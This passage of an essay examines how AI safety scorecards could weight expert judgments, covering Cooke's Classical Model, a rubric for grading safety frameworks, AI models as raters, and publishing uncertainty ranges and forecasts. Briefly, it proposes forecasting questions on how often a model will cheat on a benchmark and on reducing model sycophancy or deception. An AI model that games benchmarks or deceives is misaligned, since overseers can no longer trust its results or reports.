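| Expert B | 4 of 10 | 0.013 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 6% |

Suppose they then estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail, and A says 10 percent while B says 50. Equal weights give 30 percent. The model's weights give about 12:

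0.94 × 10 + 0.06 × 50 ≈ 12

The method would be pointless if experts differed in accuracy only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested this with 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, airport safety and disease. They shuffled the answers within each panel to create artificial experts. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce that result in only two or three studies. Some experts are therefore more accurate than others, but most are not very accurate, since only 133 of the 516 passed a conventional statistical test.

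Reputation is a poor guide to which experts are accurate. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance on test questions. Scorecard makers who choose reviewers for their standing in the field can't assume they have chosen the best judges.

Early evidence for the weights was partly circular. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later set the weights with about 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weights still beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges, although their average accuracy score was somewhat lower (0.43 against 0.54).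 Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a disaster might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke also helped run these tests and scored them with the model's own measure. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used a different measure in computer simulations. Weighting all the experts by performance clearly beat equal weights on new questions. The usual version, which drops experts below a cutoff and often leaves only one or two, did little or no better than equal weights.

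The cutoff can work badly. In a study of political violence, it gave 98 percent of the weight to one person whose accuracy score was below 0.001, and the others had scored even lower.

This was partly because many of the test questions were related. Eight of the 21 asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year, so one unexpected global surge could have made an expert wrong on many of them at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

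### What would a test for AI safety experts ask?

Good test questions for experts resemble the real questions they will be asked. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated figures that government reports later published, such as the weight of the commercial fish catch. General-knowledge questions would not work, because experts do no better on them than other people and their answers don't predict how well they judge their own field.

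AI safety has similar facts that will soon be public. An expert could estimate how often a company's next model will cheat on a particular benchmark, or how many days will pass between the model's release and the publication of its model card. For people who rate interventions, the most relevant questions would be about how much a described technique reduced sycophancy or deception in an experiment. The methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried could be used to write many such questions.

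The questions should not all depend on how fast AI improves, because most forecasters have been wrong about that in the same direction. Mixing questions about model behavior with questions about company decisions and new laws would help.

Even a good test can't directly check experts' grades, because there is no known correct grade to compare them with. And experts who are good at predicting benchmark results may not be good at predicting catastrophes.

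### A rubric for grading safety frameworks

When experts do have to give grades, a detailed rubric can at least make sure that they answer the same questions. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

| Group | Criterion | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
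| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and failed safeguards? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
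| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do independent experts check the framework and its use? |

The rubric also covers how likely a company is to follow its framework, which SaferAI's ratings do not. A grader who expected a company to abandon its promise to pause could give it a high grade for credibility and a low one for compliance.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. The survey needs the fewest resources. It would preferably include more than 20 independent experts, but Alaga and colleagues doubt that so many qualified people will often have the time. A Delphi study adds a workshop and a second round of grading. This exposes graders to new arguments, but they may move toward the views of leading experts instead of the best arguments. Keeping grades anonymous can't fully prevent this, because graders still meet in the workshop.

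The third way is an audit, in which graders see confidential documents, interview staff and watch safety tests. An audit can reveal practices that a company hasn't disclosed, but it takes more time and depends on the company's cooperation. Graders would probably also have to sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public might get the grade without the evidence behind it.

There is little evidence yet that the rubric makes grades more consistent. The paper grades only invented frameworks and reports no test of whether two graders would agree. The rubric describes the effort behind a C framework as "just short of commensurate with the stakes" and that behind a D framework as "not commensurate," so graders who disagree about the stakes will also separate C from D differently. A trial could have several people grade the same real frameworks and report their agreement as kappa, or use invented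 frameworks as vignettes to find out who grades strictly.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, they argue, but on the American school scale it would average a B-:

(5 × 4.0 + 2 × 0) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.86

For anyone who still wants a single number, one proposal is to multiply each of the three groups' scores by its own weight, then multiply the results together. This would penalize a very low score in any group, but the weights would not affect the ranking, because doubling the weight for effectiveness, for example, doubles every company's total. To make effectiveness matter more, a grader would have to raise that score to a power, such as by squaring it.

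### AI models as researchers and raters

AI models can help by finding evidence, which is easier to check than a judgment. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for evidence and people check what it returned. They concluded that agents could not yet replace human researchers. Newer agents probably search better, but this division of labor still makes sense because a person can open a document and see whether it supports a claim. Checking whether a company deserves its grade takes about as much expertise as assigning the grade.

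AI models have a weaker record as raters. In the TASTE test, most of them matched experts' preferences between safety proposals about as often as random guessing would.

Simulated experts look more promising when the task is to estimate a probability. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as Delphi panelists and cites earlier work in which models were nearly as accurate as human crowds on forecasting questions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, simulated experts can produce estimates that correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers, but it is unresolved whether the estimates are calibrated. If they are, events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time.

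A high correlation doesn't show that a model's estimates are accurate. If the true chances of three events are 20, 40 and 60 percent and a model estimates 2, 4 and 6 percent, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every estimate is a tenth of the true value. A regulator could use such a model to rank risks but not to judge whether any of them is acceptable. For many AI risks, the true chances are unknown and human experts disagree, so it is also unclear what to compare the model's estimates against.

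An AI panel is cheap to rerun, but averaging a hundred answers from one model removes only the random differences between them. Any error the model learned in training stays in the average. The most capable models also come from companies that the scorecards grade, so a scorecard that used Claude to grade Anthropic would need to show that models from other companies give similar grades.

### What to publish with a score

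Scorecard makers could also publish more of what they already collect. Alaga and colleagues suggest reporting how much graders differed on each criterion, along with the graders' reasons and main uncertainties.

The Future of Life Institute has a good reason to keep individual reviewers' grades confidential. If it published them by name, a researcher who gave a company an F might lose a grant, a job offer or access to the company's models. Some reviewers would grade more kindly, and others would refuse to take part.

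Releasing individual answers without names keeps most of that protection. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), which used Cooke's model, experts gave their estimates privately to a facilitator, who showed the individual results without names. The Delphi study of AI risks lists many of its participants as authors but publishes their answers without names.

It is harder to keep seven reviewers anonymous than 272, especially if only one of the seven is known for work on, say, whistleblowing. The institute could list the grades for each domain in random order, without labels linking a reviewer's grades across domains. Readers could then see whether a C meant agreement or a split, but not whether the same strict reviewer had lowered several grades.

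A reviewer's uncertainty is also worth recording. Under the IDEA protocol, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. At present, a secretive company and a company with well-documented failures could both get a plain D. A reviewer using ranges could give the first a D with a plausible range from F to B, and the second a D with almost no range.

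Readers need to know what a published range covers. The Delphi study's 95 percent interval for the risk of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true risk could be well outside that interval if the experts share a mistake.

Scorecard makers can test their weights before publication by ranking the companies under several reasonable sets of weights and reporting the range of ranks each company gets. This is easy for SaferAI, which scores each criterion separately. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* would first have to write down how much each indicator counted in their grades.

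The least common practice would be the most informative in the long run. Along with their grades, reviewers could record predictions about events before the next edition, such as an 80 percent chance that a company will publish a model card on the day it releases its next major model. A standard score, for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

if the company does: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

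if it does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A reviewer who always predicted 50 percent would score 0.25. After a few editions, the institute would know which reviewers regularly beat that score and have a set of test questions for weighting them as Cooke does. The institute should keep the predictions sealed until the events have passed, because a company that read them could decide to prove a reviewer wrong.
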